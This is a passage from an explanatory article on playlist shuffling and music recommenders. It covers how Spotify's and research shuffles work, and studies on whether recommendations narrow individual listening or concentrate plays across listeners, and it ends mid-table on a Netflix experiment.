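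### Adding songs to the shuffle

Under Presti and colleagues' definition, a shuffle uses no data from outside the listening session. Fewer Repeats does use such data, so it is more than a shuffle, and Spotify's Smart Shuffle goes further by adding songs.

In March 2023, Spotify launched Smart Shuffle, which has little in common with Apple's slider of the same name. It shuffles a playlist and inserts recommendations chosen to suit it, each marked with a sparkle symbol. In playlists of more than 15 songs, it adds one recommendation for every three tracks. If that means three of the listener's own tracks, a quarter of the queue is programmed listening, even though the listener pressed play on a playlist they had made. Listeners can save a recommendation to the playlist or remove it with a minus button, and Spotify takes removals into account next time.

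Premium users can turn Smart Shuffle off. Spotify made it the default mobile play mode for free-tier users in 13 countries, including Brazil, India and Canada.

### Letting listeners set the rules

Presti and colleagues' Ruffle, a shuffling system that works on Spotify playlists, leaves more of the decisions to the listener. It has a slider for each of 18 properties, such as artist, genre, release year and tempo. A setting of 0 means the property should change from one song to the next, 1 means it should stay the same, and 0.5 means it has no influence.

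After each song, Ruffle gives every remaining song a weight and draws the next one in proportion to those weights. For each property, a song that matches the one just played gets a factor of $2s$, where $s$ is the slider setting, and a song that differs gets $2(1-s)$. A tiny constant keeps every factor above zero, and a song's weight is the product of its factors.

Suppose a listener sets Ruffle's artist slider to 0.25 and its genre slider to 0.75, so the artist should usually change and the genre should usually stay the same. A song by a new artist in the same genre scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A song that matches on both or neither scores 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. A song by the same artist in a different genre scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The preferred kind of song is therefore nine times as likely as the least preferred kind. Another slider makes Ruffle take account of songs before the last one, so that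 changes can be more gradual. A known weakness is that songs that never fit the settings pile up at the end of the playlist.

Presti and colleagues asked 23 people to try the tool. Nineteen liked it, one did not, and 22 said they would use it in a music player. But there was no control group, and people who agree to test a new tool may be generous about it. The answers on settings are more informative. Twelve people reported their favourite combination, and all twelve were different. Thirteen people wanted a small set of saved presets, five wanted to choose their settings once, and five wanted to adjust them every session. Only one ready-made preset, which kept the genre constant and varied the artist and album, clearly did better than the two that the designers expected people to dislike. The preset that worked like Fisher-Yates did not clearly do better than those two.

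### Which songs get heard

How services shuffle matters because shuffle is common. Oh, Yun and colleagues (2023) found in *MUSE* that shuffle accounted for 40.2% of sessions in a dataset Spotify released for research.

The order of a playlist can affect which songs people hear, as well as when, because most playlists are probably too long to play to the end. *The impact of playlist characteristics on coherence in user-curated music playlists* (Schweiger, Parada-Cabaleiro and Schedl, 2025) used a million playlists that people in the United States made between 2010 and 2017. They averaged 66 songs, or nearly four hours at three and a half minutes a song. In Presti and colleagues' first survey, 55% of respondents listened to music for two hours a day or less, so they could not finish such a playlist in a day. Neither source measured when people stop, so it is an inference that they often stop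 before the end. Albums are shorter, but more than half of the streaming users in *Headphones on the wire* (2017) played fewer than 5% of them in full.

A song's position in the order largely determines whether it is played. A listener who plays 15 songs from a 66-song playlist in each of ten sessions, starting from the top each time, hears the same 15 songs ten times and never reaches the other 51. With a uniform shuffle, each song has a 23% chance of being played in a session and is played 2.3 times on average over the ten sessions, but about five songs will still not have been played. A player that always put the least recently heard songs first would get through the whole list by the fifth session. Fewer Repeats falls between the uniform shuffle and that player, depending on how many orders it draws.

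Spacing out artists, by contrast, makes the number of songs a listener hears by each artist more predictable. Suppose someone hears the first five songs of the 20-song playlist with four by one artist. With either method, one of the five is by that artist on average. But a uniform shuffle plays none of the artist's songs 28% of the time and two or more 25% of the time, whereas even spacing would usually play exactly one.

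A song placed near the front may still not be played in full. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) reports that listeners skip a quarter of streamed songs within five seconds and play only about half to the end. Some listeners also don't want even exposure. Fewer Repeats counts plays anywhere on Spotify, so a song that someone has just sought out comes later when their playlists are shuffled. Five people in Presti and colleagues' first survey asked for the opposite, a shuffle that gives priority to songs they play often.

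The order also affects what recommenders learn. Oh and colleagues found that the models they tested were much worse at predicting the next song in shuffled sessions. Pairs of consecutive songs that appeared only once in the data were about 1.5 times as common in those sessions. This is partly unavoidable, because a shuffle picks the next song without regard to taste. To help the models, they inserted songs into the shuffled training sessions, choosing ones that often follow each other elsewhere.

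### Whether people enjoy one order more than another

Radio DJs work as if order matters. In *Evaluating Mobile Music Experiences*, Ankolekar, Sandholm and Yu questioned 15 DJs at college stations in the United States and Canada. Many grouped songs by genre or the subject of the lyrics, and they tended to use pitch, tempo or loudness to raise or lower the energy of a show.

Listeners disagree about whether order matters. In one study that Schweiger and colleagues review, half of the participants agreed that the order doesn't matter if they like the songs. In another, two-thirds said it was important, especially for making songs blend well. Several more found that people care about order but rank it below other qualities. *Current Challenges and Visions in Music Recommender Systems Research* (2017), an earlier review, cites one study in which users ranked order second to last among the criteria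 for a good playlist, and another in which some people did not notice that the songs had a particular order. It also reports that a single song someone loves or hates can strongly affect their opinion of a whole playlist. These studies mostly record what people say about order, which may differ from how order affects their enjoyment as they listen.

Schweiger and colleagues distinguish between playlists that shuffling harms and those it barely affects, which may explain part of the disagreement. A playlist of dubstep, a style of electronic music, might stay at around 140 beats per minute throughout, so shuffling it does little harm. A workout playlist that starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down for the cool-down progresses just as smoothly, but shuffling destroys that progression. Some songs also belong together, such as "Speak to Me" and "Breathe", the opening tracks of Pink Floyd's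 *The Dark Side of the Moon*. If the effect of shuffling depends on the playlist, asking people whether order matters in general will produce mixed answers.

Researchers have also tested whether the order of a playlist helps a model predict the next song. *The Importance of Song Context and Song Order* (2018) found that order did not help in two collections of hand-made playlists, although knowing which songs were already in the playlist did. Other experiments reviewed by Schweiger and colleagues found that transitions between songs were useful, and one of these got similar results with the playlists reversed. These tests give only indirect evidence about enjoyment. A playlist may list songs in the order its owner added them, and a model can learn nothing about good sequences from that. *The algorithmic nature of song-sequencing* (2024), a study of how musicians order the tracks on albums,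 still listed as an open question whether changing the order could make listening more enjoyable.

There is even less evidence on whether shuffling changes what people like. It could do so by changing which songs they hear often, since repeated exposure can affect liking, as a later section explains. But a search of the literature found no trial that gave some people a shuffled order and others a fixed one and then compared their tastes. Despite its title, *Do the shuffle* (Sanfilippo, Spiro and colleagues, 2020) used shuffling only to sample the music libraries of 397 people, who answered questions about the tracks that came up. It did not test the effects of shuffling.

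Spotify could run such a trial fairly easily with its two shuffle modes, but it would have to assign them at random. Comparing subscribers who kept Fewer Repeats with those who switched to Standard Shuffle would not be enough, because people who change their shuffle settings probably differ from those who don't.

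## Do recommendations narrow what each person hears?

Shuffle mostly rearranges songs that a listener has already chosen, whereas a recommender chooses some of the songs. If it keeps offering people more of what they already play, their listening could narrow, as the filter-bubble idea predicts. Researchers at Spotify found that people hear a narrower range through recommendations than through their own choices. But in France, researchers found that people who use recommendations, or who stream at all, tend to hear more variety than those who don't. These findings can all be true, because the teams measured variety differently and compared different things.

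### Two ways to measure variety

A common measure is Shannon entropy, which appeared earlier as a measure of how unpredictable a coin sequence is. Applied to listening, it depends on how a person's plays divide between genres:

$$H=-\sum_{g}s_g\ln s_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of plays that goes to genre $g$. Someone who plays only one genre has an entropy of 0, and someone who splits their plays evenly over four genres has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If 70% of plays go to one genre and 10% to each of the other three, the large share contributes 0.25 and each small one 0.23, for a total of 0.94. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of genres that would have the same entropy if played equally, which is about 2.6 in this example.

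Entropy ignores how alike the genres are, the same weakness as in the earlier example of the two Beatles songs. Anderson and colleagues therefore used the generalist-specialist score, which is based on distances in Spotify's embedding. The score is the average cosine similarity between the songs a person plays and the centre of their listening:

$$GS=\frac{\sum_j w_j\cos(s_j,\mu)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of times the person has played song $s_j$, and $\mu$ is the average of all their plays. A lower score means more variety, because the songs lie further from the centre. In two dimensions, a listener who alternates between songs at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) has a centre at (0.9, 0.3) and a score of 0.95. One who alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a centre at (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 0.71. If each song counted as its own category, both listeners would have the same entropy,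 0.69.

Among Spotify's users, the generalist-specialist score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy over genres. The correlation is negative because variety raises entropy and lowers the score, so the two measures usually agree. However, each can mislead. For example, someone who plays only Bach and death metal gets a low score, as if they listened widely, although they have just two narrow interests that are far apart.

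### Chosen and recommended listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues had records of about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019. They focused on paying subscribers, because Spotify limits what people on its free tier can pick. They scored how varied each person's organic listening was, and did the same for programmed listening. For the vast majority, programmed listening was less varied.

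The researchers expected recommended listening to be less varied than listening people chose themselves, since recommenders look for songs similar to those a person has played, but the size of the gap surprised them. They suggest that recommendations may push people towards narrower listening, or that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for songs themselves when they want something different. For example, a radio stream that starts from one song is supposed to sound like that song, so a person who uses radio for an hour of quiet piano music will get a high similarity score for that hour without having lost interest in other music.

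The score also tends to be higher when it covers fewer songs. Suppose a person's songs are all unrelated, at right angles to each other in the embedding. Two such songs give a score of 0.71, four give 0.50 and sixteen give 0.25. Someone who plays far fewer programmed songs than organic ones could therefore look narrower in their programmed listening even if both came from the same mix. Anderson and colleagues did not adjust for this when they compared the two scores. The difference in song counts probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because real songs cluster and the score stabilises once someone has played a lot of them. Across all listening, they found only a slight link between how much people play and how varied their listening is.

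Subscribers' variety scores were fairly stable over time. Their scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 with their scores a year later. Still, some people's listening broadened over that year and other people's narrowed. Those whose listening broadened played more from their own playlists and saved collections than those whose listening narrowed, and less from every kind of programmed source, including radio, charts and editorial playlists.

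This may not mean that moving away from recommendations broadens listening. If programmed listening is narrower for any reason, a person who does less of it will usually score as more varied, whether or not the recommender has changed their taste. A new interest could also cause both changes. Someone who discovers Brazilian music through a friend might start building playlists of it, which would raise their variety and cut the share of their listening that the service picks.

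Varied listening is also linked with subscribing, though this matters more to Spotify than to listeners. Anderson and colleagues compared people who played similar amounts. Among the least active subscribers, those with narrow listening left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above it for those with varied listening. Among the most active users of the free tier, the most varied listeners subscribed at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points above it for the narrowest.

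Broadening people's listening may not make them more likely to keep subscribing. People who love music may both explore more and value a subscription more. Shared accounts could also produce a link between varied listening and staying subscribed, since a family of four on one login would look like one person with very wide tastes and would be reluctant to cancel. Anderson and colleagues say that their data cannot settle the cause, and that a simple experiment might not either, since "diverse" music can be anything from a careful selection to a random one.

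### A trial with podcasts

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because chance decides who gets which recommendations. The largest relevant trial is about podcasts rather than music. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed a test that Spotify ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service.

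Everyone in the test saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For 405,401 people, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country. The suggestions stayed the same throughout the test, and the row disappeared once a person streamed or followed any podcast.

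The personalised row raised podcast streams per person by 28.9% and brought in 36% more listeners. Holtz and colleagues measured variety as entropy across 13 podcast categories, such as comedy, true crime and sport. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. The distance between individual listeners' mixes of categories and the group's average mix rose by 6%, so listeners became less alike (see the next section).

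Spotify assigned people to the two groups at random, but the 11.5% figure is not a straightforward causal effect. The people who went on to stream a podcast were not comparable across the groups, because personalised suggestions led some people to stream who would not have done so from the popular list. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each group.

| | Popular suggestions | Personalised suggestions |
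|---|---|---|
| People who would stream either way | 10, average entropy 0.6 | 10, average entropy 0.6 |
| People who stream only with personalised suggestions | 0 | 4, average entropy 0.2 |
| Average entropy among those who streamed | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Average entropy over all 100 people | 0.060 | 0.068 |

Nobody's listening has narrowed in this example. Average entropy among those who streamed falls by 19% because four people have started listening to podcasts and have tried only a show or two. If people who streamed nothing count as having an entropy of 0, the average over everybody rises by 13%. In the real data, the direction of the result also depended on who was included in the average. Over all participants, personalisation raised average entropy by 21%, which is about what one would expect from 36% more listeners with 11.5% lower average entropy, since 1.36 × 0.885 is 1.20.

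So Holtz and colleagues tried to isolate the people who would have streamed a podcast whichever row they saw, whom they call "always takers". They used a method called principal stratification:

- Anyone who streamed with the popular row must be an always taker, if personalised suggestions put nobody off.
- Anyone who streamed nothing with the personalised row would not have streamed with the popular one either.
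- People who streamed with the personalised row might be always takers or might have streamed only because of it. The researchers estimated the probability of each from a person's age, gender and length of time on Spotify, and weighted that person's listening accordingly.

Always takers are people who would stream podcasts with or without personalised recommendations. Personalisation reduced the entropy of their streams, a measure of variety, by an estimated 11.3% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 12.3%). These listeners also streamed slightly fewer podcasts, so the whole rise in streams came from new listeners.

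The method assumes that always takers and newcomers of the same age, gender and account age would have equally varied listening. That is doubtful, because a 30-year-old who would have tried a podcast anyway is probably keener on podcasts than one who needed the right suggestion. Age, gender and account age also do little to distinguish the two groups, so it is unsurprising that the corrected figure is almost the same as the uncorrected one. The correction makes the result more credible but does not remove the selection problem.

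The effect is modest. A drop of 0.07 from an average of about 0.62 is roughly the difference between splitting plays 69 to 31 between two categories and splitting them 76 to 24. Some of the drop may also come from how podcasts are labelled. Spotify's researchers divided each stream equally among a show's category tags, and a show called *World's Best Parents* had four. Someone who played only one episode of it would have an entropy of 1.39, as high as someone who played four shows from four categories, compared with 0 for someone who played one episode of a show with a single tag. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far personalisation led people to shows with fewer tags, which would lower entropy even among people who played only one show.

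Both groups in the trial received recommendations, so it also doesn't show what happens without them. Holtz and colleagues found that personalised suggestions produced narrower listening than a list of the most popular podcasts. Such a list can easily contain comedy, news and true crime, whereas suggestions based on one person's taste may resemble each other. Spotify kept a small set of users out of all experiments on its home page, and these people never saw the row. They would have made a useful third group, but the analysis leaves them out.

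Holtz and colleagues also checked whether the suggestions affected what people looked for elsewhere in the app, through search or their saved library. In the personalised group, entropy was 17.7% lower for podcasts started from the home page and 3.3% lower for those started elsewhere. The 3.3% difference might mean that the recommendations changed what people sought out, or that people found a podcast on the home page and returned to it through their library, which would count as starting it elsewhere.

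In the weeks after the two-week trial, the differences between what the two groups played shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. Spotify removed the row for a while, then gave everybody the personalised version in late May, lower on the page. Nobody in the trial had years of personalised suggestions, as music listeners normally do.

The result does not hold for every recommender. Holtz and colleagues cite two other field experiments, both outside music. On a news site, personalisation reduced the variety of what each person read, including in parts of the site that were not personalised. In a trial on product sales, recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher. The experiments used different algorithms, and the sales trial measured which products people bought but not what kinds they were.

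### Counting different songs

Villermet and colleagues measured roughly how much people repeated songs, using dispersion, which is the number of different songs a person played divided by their total number of plays. Someone who plays 100 different songs once each has a dispersion of 1, while someone who plays four songs 25 times each has a dispersion of 0.04.

They sorted Deezer subscribers into four types according to how much of their listening was organic, algorithmic or editorial. The middle columns of this table describe a typical member of each type, and the last column gives average dispersion over the hours of the day.

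| Type of listener | Share of subscribers | Organic plays | Algorithmic plays | Editorial plays | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11% | 36% | 58% | 6% | 0.39 |
| Editorial | 8% | 55% | 7% | 38% | 0.41 |
| Organic | 19% | 70% | 23% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Very organic | 62% | 94% | 2% | 4% | 0.28 |

Villermet and colleagues found that the people who used recommendations least repeated songs most. This was also true among people who listened equally often, which matters because people repeat songs more as they play more music. Even the organic type, who took fewer than a third of their plays from recommendations, listened to about as varied a mix of songs as the heaviest users of algorithms.

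This may seem to contradict the Spotify findings, but the two teams measured different things. Consider two invented listeners with 100 plays each.

| | 100 techno tracks, once each | One folk, one jazz, one metal and one opera track, 25 times each |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Entropy over genres | 0 | 1.39 |
| Generalist-specialist score | Close to 1 | About 0.5, if the tracks are unrelated |

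The techno fan is the varied listener by dispersion, but as narrow as possible by the other two measures. An endless stream of similar songs can do well on dispersion and badly on the generalist-specialist score. Recommendations could therefore reduce repetition while keeping people within a smaller area of music.

Villermet and colleagues also found that each type of listener repeated songs most in the route they used most. Very organic listeners repeatedly played a few favourites from their libraries, but when they tried algorithmic or editorial playlists, they heard mostly different songs. People who relied on algorithms repeated songs more within their algorithmic listening and explored more elsewhere. Listeners may use the route they know best as a library and the others to explore. Villermet and colleagues concluded that recommendation has no single effect on variety and suggested the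 term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles".

Their study is observational too. People who want unfamiliar songs may turn to recommendations for that reason, so the heavier users might have repeated songs less than others anyway. But the study counts against the idea that people who rely on recommendations end up hearing a smaller set of songs than people who rely on their own libraries.

The team also compared subscribers with French radio stations. Most types of listener had a higher dispersion than most stations, but two public stations, France Musique and FIP, had a higher dispersion than every type of listener. Radio is a sensible comparison because it was the main way of hearing recommended music before streaming. But the measure puts radio at a disadvantage, since a station that plays 12 songs an hour around the clock makes more than 100,000 plays a year, compared with about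 5,900 for the average subscriber. A station with a dispersion of only 0.04 would still have played over 4,000 different songs. No listener hears them all, so dispersion doesn't show how varied the radio sounds to someone who listens for an hour a day.

### Streaming compared with not streaming

Studies that compare streamers with non-streamers measure the combined effect of the catalogue and the recommender. Streamers can choose from tens of millions of songs even without recommendations, while someone who doesn't stream may have only a radio and some CDs. These studies may therefore find that streamers hear more variety even if the recommender narrows their listening.

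*Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) used a 2018 survey of people in France. Of the 7,968 who listened to music, 1,953 used streaming. Simply comparing streamers with other listeners would be misleading, because the streamers were 14 years younger on average and twice as likely to have a degree.

Coavoux and Aussant used matching, which selects people who don't stream but resemble those who do in other respects. They matched people on age, education, income, parents' occupations and internet use. They also matched on tastes formed before streaming existed, including how many genres a person heard at age 12 and how many their parents listened to. After matching, any difference in the variety of music the two groups now hear is more likely to come from streaming.

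Coavoux and Aussant found that people who streamed consumed a wider variety of music, films and television, with by far the largest difference in television. But in the main analysis, streaming made no statistically significant difference to the number of music genres people said they liked. The difference became significant when they left out the controls for digital habits, and again when they included people aged 20 and under.

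It isn't obvious which version is better. If people who are comfortable online both stream more and have broader tastes, the controls belong in the analysis. If taking up streaming leads people to do more things online, which then broadens their tastes, the controls remove part of the effect being studied. Matching also can't account for traits the survey didn't record. People matched on schooling and childhood may still differ in curiosity, and the more curious may be more likely to subscribe.

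Following the same people before and after they take up streaming reduces that problem. Anderson and colleagues cite a panel study that tracked listening across many platforms and found that people played more music, and a wider variety of it, when they adopted streaming. Lifelong curiosity could not explain this change, but a sudden new interest in music could lead someone both to subscribe and to explore.

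Coavoux and Aussant suggest that streaming affects people's consumption mainly by changing what the market offers them, and less by changing how they experience culture. If so, recommenders account for only a small part of streaming's effect. They also warn that platforms widen the gap in variety between social classes, because educated people are more likely to stream and gain variety when they do.

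### Does the listener or the algorithm do the narrowing?

A log of plays may look like evidence of a filter bubble even when the service offers a wide range of music and the listener narrows it by repeatedly choosing what is familiar. *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (2021) describes the sociologist Camille Roth's distinction between algorithms that "read our minds", helping people find what they would have looked for anyway, and algorithms that "change our minds" by distorting their preferences.

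Records of plays can't separate what a service recommends from what the listener chooses. Suppose a personal mix offers ten songs, four of them new to the listener, who skips three of the new songs and one of the familiar ones. One of the six songs played is new, or 17%. A researcher who sees only the plays might conclude that the service offers little new music, when 40% of the songs it offered were new.

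Shakespeare and Roth surveyed Deezer users on how much novelty they wanted from its algorithms, then used behavioural data to find out how much the algorithms had offered them and how much they had chosen to play. Users commonly said they wanted a balance of new and familiar music, but they chose less novelty than the algorithms offered. Researchers call this a self-imposed filter bubble, because people's own selections limit what they hear.

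This is good evidence against the simplest version of the filter bubble, in which a person eager for new music can't get it from the service. The algorithm may still play a part, since people may skip new songs because the service chose them badly. *Shakespeare and Roth's* comparison also concerns novelty rather than variety. A person might accept few new songs and still have wide tastes, or accept many within one genre.

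After the three skips, the service may offer two new songs next time instead of four, leaving the listener fewer to choose from. Once this feedback loop begins, it makes little sense to ask whether the listener or the service is responsible for the narrowing.

A one-week trial by Anderson and colleagues suggests that this loop may be strongest for people whose tastes are already narrow. They randomly varied how Spotify picked songs for 540,000 people on its free tier who opened playlists devoted to particular decades. Picking songs close to each person's usual listening, instead of the most popular songs, raised streams by 26% for people with narrow tastes and by 10% for people with varied ones. A service that wants more plays therefore gains most by offering similar music to the people who already hear the least variety. The trial did not measure whether their listening narrowed further.

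Some resistance to new music comes from a general preference for familiar songs, not from software. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), which combines Deezer's listening records with a survey, finds that people exploring an unfamiliar genre start with tracks that are more popular and less typical of it, then move on to less popular, more typical ones. If a recommender opens with the genre's most typical track, the listener might skip it, and the system might record a dislike of the genre even though the listener would have accepted a more accessible track.

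Recommenders can also narrow people's listening only so much if people mostly ignore them. A five-month study of 4,000 randomly selected users of a streaming platform, described in Orange's *Music recommendation algorithms*, found that they generally chose their own songs, often through search and artists' discographies. For other media, *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, concludes that the evidence fits narrower exposure better than complete isolation from other content.

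### How the findings fit together

A single hypothetical listener can fit nearly all these results. Before subscribing to a streaming service, she plays folk and jazz equally. Afterwards, 60 of every 100 plays are organic and 40 are programmed.

| | Folk | Jazz | Metal | Pop | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before streaming | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Streaming, organic plays | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1.39 |
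| Streaming, programmed plays | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Streaming, all plays | 51 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 1.23 |

Her listening is more varied than before she subscribed, as Coavoux and Aussant would expect. Her programmed listening is much narrower than her organic listening, as Anderson and colleagues found. If the 40 programmed plays are 40 different songs and the organic plays are a few favourites repeated, her listening also fits the pattern Villermet and colleagues describe.

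The table still doesn't show how the recommender affected her listening. If she found metal and pop through friends, dropping the programmed plays would raise her entropy from 1.23 to 1.39, and the recommender is narrowing her listening. If she found them last year in a personalised playlist and saved the songs, her plays of those songs now count as organic. Without the recommender she might still be playing only folk and jazz, with an entropy of 0.69. Both histories produce the same figures for this year, so comparing organic with programmed plays can't distinguish them. A researcher would need to know where she first heard each song, or to randomly assign people to go without recommendations for long enough to see what they found by themselves.

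The data are also old. The French survey dates from 2018, and the Spotify and Deezer records and the podcast trial date from 2018 and 2019. Recommenders have changed a great deal since then, and so has the amount of listening they choose on some services. Systems that accept written requests for something unfamiliar might widen what people hear, while continuous personal streams that fill more of the day might narrow it.

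Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. On Spotify, subscribers aged 45 and over tended to have less varied organic listening than those aged 18 to 24, but more varied programmed listening. A recommender may be the main source of variety for an older listener who mostly replays the records of their youth, but the narrowest part of the day's listening for a 20-year-old who searches widely.

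## Do recommendations push everyone towards the same music?

A recommender can widen every listener's range and still reduce variety across the population. Suppose there are four listeners, and one plays only song A, another only B, another only C and the last only D. If a recommender leads all four to play just A and B, each person now plays two songs instead of one, but the group as a whole plays two instead of four.

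| Situation | What the four people play | Songs per person | Songs with any listeners | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | A; B; C; D | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Everyone plays A and B | A and B each | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two camps | A; A; B; B | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Everyone plays everything | A, B, C and D each | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

When everyone moves to A and B, each person's variety doubles while the population's halves. The last column is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few products dominate a market. It adds up the squares of the songs' shares of all plays:

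$$HHI=\sum_j s_j^2$$

Four songs with a quarter of the plays each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and one song with all the plays would give 1.

The concentration index is 0.50 both when four people all play songs A and B equally and when two play only A and two play only B, although everyone's listening is identical in the first case and the two pairs share no songs in the second. Plays can therefore become more concentrated on a few songs without listeners becoming more alike, and vice versa. Many studies measure only one of these. The Spotify podcast trial measured how alike listeners were and found that personalised suggestions made them less alike, even as each heard a narrower mix.

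### Pulled towards the middle

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, use a simulation to separate the effect on each person from the effect on the population. They place every item on a line of genres, so each user's choices have an average position and a spread. Diversity between users is the variance of their average positions, and diversity within users is the variance of each user's choices, averaged over all users.

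| | Listener 1 plays songs at | Listener 2 plays songs at | Diversity between users | Diversity within users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −4 and −2 | 2 and 4 | 9 | 1 |
| After | −2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both listeners have moved towards the middle and now share a song, but neither has a wider range than before.

Much the same happened in the simulation, which had 1,000 users. Each chose one item a round for 100 rounds, from a catalogue that grew by five items each round. A user's enjoyment was the item's quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's taste. Users had only rough estimates of both, so information from the recommender could change their choices. Anwar and colleagues tried three recommenders that relied on past behaviour. One showed how often people had chosen each item, another gave more weight to the choices of similar users, and a third combined the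 two. All three greatly reduced the diversity between users but hardly changed the average diversity of each user's own choices.

A feedback loop caused this. Most users had tastes near the middle of the line, so items there collected the most plays, and the recommenders then promoted those items to everyone. People with unusual tastes moved furthest from what they liked. Their range widened while the range of people near the middle shrank, and neither change was visible in the average.

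Anwar and colleagues define the strength of a filter bubble as diversity between users divided by diversity within them. In the two-listener example, this ratio falls from 9 to 1, so the bubble has weakened by their definition. But a filter bubble usually means that a person is confined to a narrow range, and neither listener's range has widened.

When a recommender judged each item's popularity only against others in its genre, users still became more alike, but each explored a much wider range. A recommender that favoured niche items made users less alike and also widened the range each explored. However, the simulation did not let anyone choose the same item twice. Music listeners can go back to their favourites when the suggestions don't suit them, so the pull towards the same items is probably weaker in music.

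Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their simulation, people narrow their own choices even without a recommender, because enjoying one item makes them expect to enjoy similar ones. If someone has no expectations about any item and then tries one worth 0.5 to them, their estimate for the item next to it might rise to 0.25, and for one two steps away to only 0.125, so they try the neighbouring item next. A recommender adds information about how much people in general value the distant items, so each person explores more widely. But it also leads everyone towards the same parts of the catalogue, so their choices become more alike.

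### How popularity feeds on itself

The best-known experiment on popularity in music, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), tested the effect of showing people download counts, not personalised recommendations. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

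In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among people who saw no download counts. A song's success was also harder to predict, because its share of downloads differed more between worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

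A simple calculation shows how popularity can produce both effects. If 1,000 people each toss a coin to decide which of two equally good songs to download, each song will almost certainly end up with between 45% and 55% of the downloads. Suppose instead that each person's chance of choosing a song is proportional to its downloads so far, with each song starting on one. Every final split is then equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one song ends up with more than three-quarters of the downloads, and nobody could say in advance which one.

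Participants in Music Lab did not follow the download counts nearly so closely. In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid, in random order. Another gave a stronger signal by listing them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and the songs' success was both more unequal and more unpredictable. That column is a popularity chart, about the simplest recommender possible. Some of the increase may have come from the songs' positions rather than the counts.

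Later experiments support the main result. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with a very different pool of participants and got similar results. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes an online music market with 12,207 participants, some of whom saw false counts that inverted the songs' popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold across the market as a whole.

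A personalised recommender can concentrate plays on fewer songs even when it gives each listener different recommendations. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, studied this effect in product sales, using a mathematical model and simulations with working recommenders. They found that each person could buy a wider variety of products while sales overall became less varied, because a recommender often pushes similar people towards the same products.

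Collaborative filtering can make each person's collection more varied while concentrating listening on popular songs. In a group of 100 fans of one folk singer, for example, ten might also play song X and three others song Y. The filter offers X to the 90 fans who don't play it, because more of the singer's fans play X than Y. If a third of them accept, thirty people have a new song they like and a more varied collection. But X now has 40 listeners and Y still has three, so X's share of the two songs' combined listeners has risen from 77% to 93%. Y might have suited many of those fans just as well. Fleder and Hosanagar found that basic design choices affect the outcome, so concentration is not inevitable.

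Some convergence would be reasonable if people liked the same things, so Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used simulations to test whether recommenders make people more alike than their preferences justify. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for rerunning such simulations, describes the setup. Each simulated user saw a ranked list with some new items mixed in at random, and chose one item with imperfect knowledge of its value and a tendency to favour items near the top. The recommender learned from users' choices only once in some runs, and in others it retrained repeatedly on choices that its earlier recommendations had influenced.

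In a simulation, training a recommender on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced made users more alike than recommendations that perfectly matched their tastes would have. Users did not value their choices correspondingly more, so the extra similarity did not come from better recommendations. The size of the effect depends on the researchers' assumptions about how people behave.

### What happened when Netflix improved its recommender

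The largest recent experiment tested a modern personalised recommender for films and television rather than music. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. In this type of test, called a holdback, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got the live version, which Netflix's engineers went on improving.

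During the test, the engineers changed the structure and training of the ranking models, the weight given to signals such as viewing time and ratings, and the data the models used. They also added specialised rankers for particular parts of the app. They did not design any of the changes to favour titles by popularity.

The researchers ranked titles by their plays during the test. They called the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle tail, and the bottom half the long tail. With the improving recommender, superstars' share of both recommendations and plays fell. Most of the share they lost went to the middle tail, and the long tail's share barely changed.

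| Outcome | Change with the improving recommender |
|---|---|
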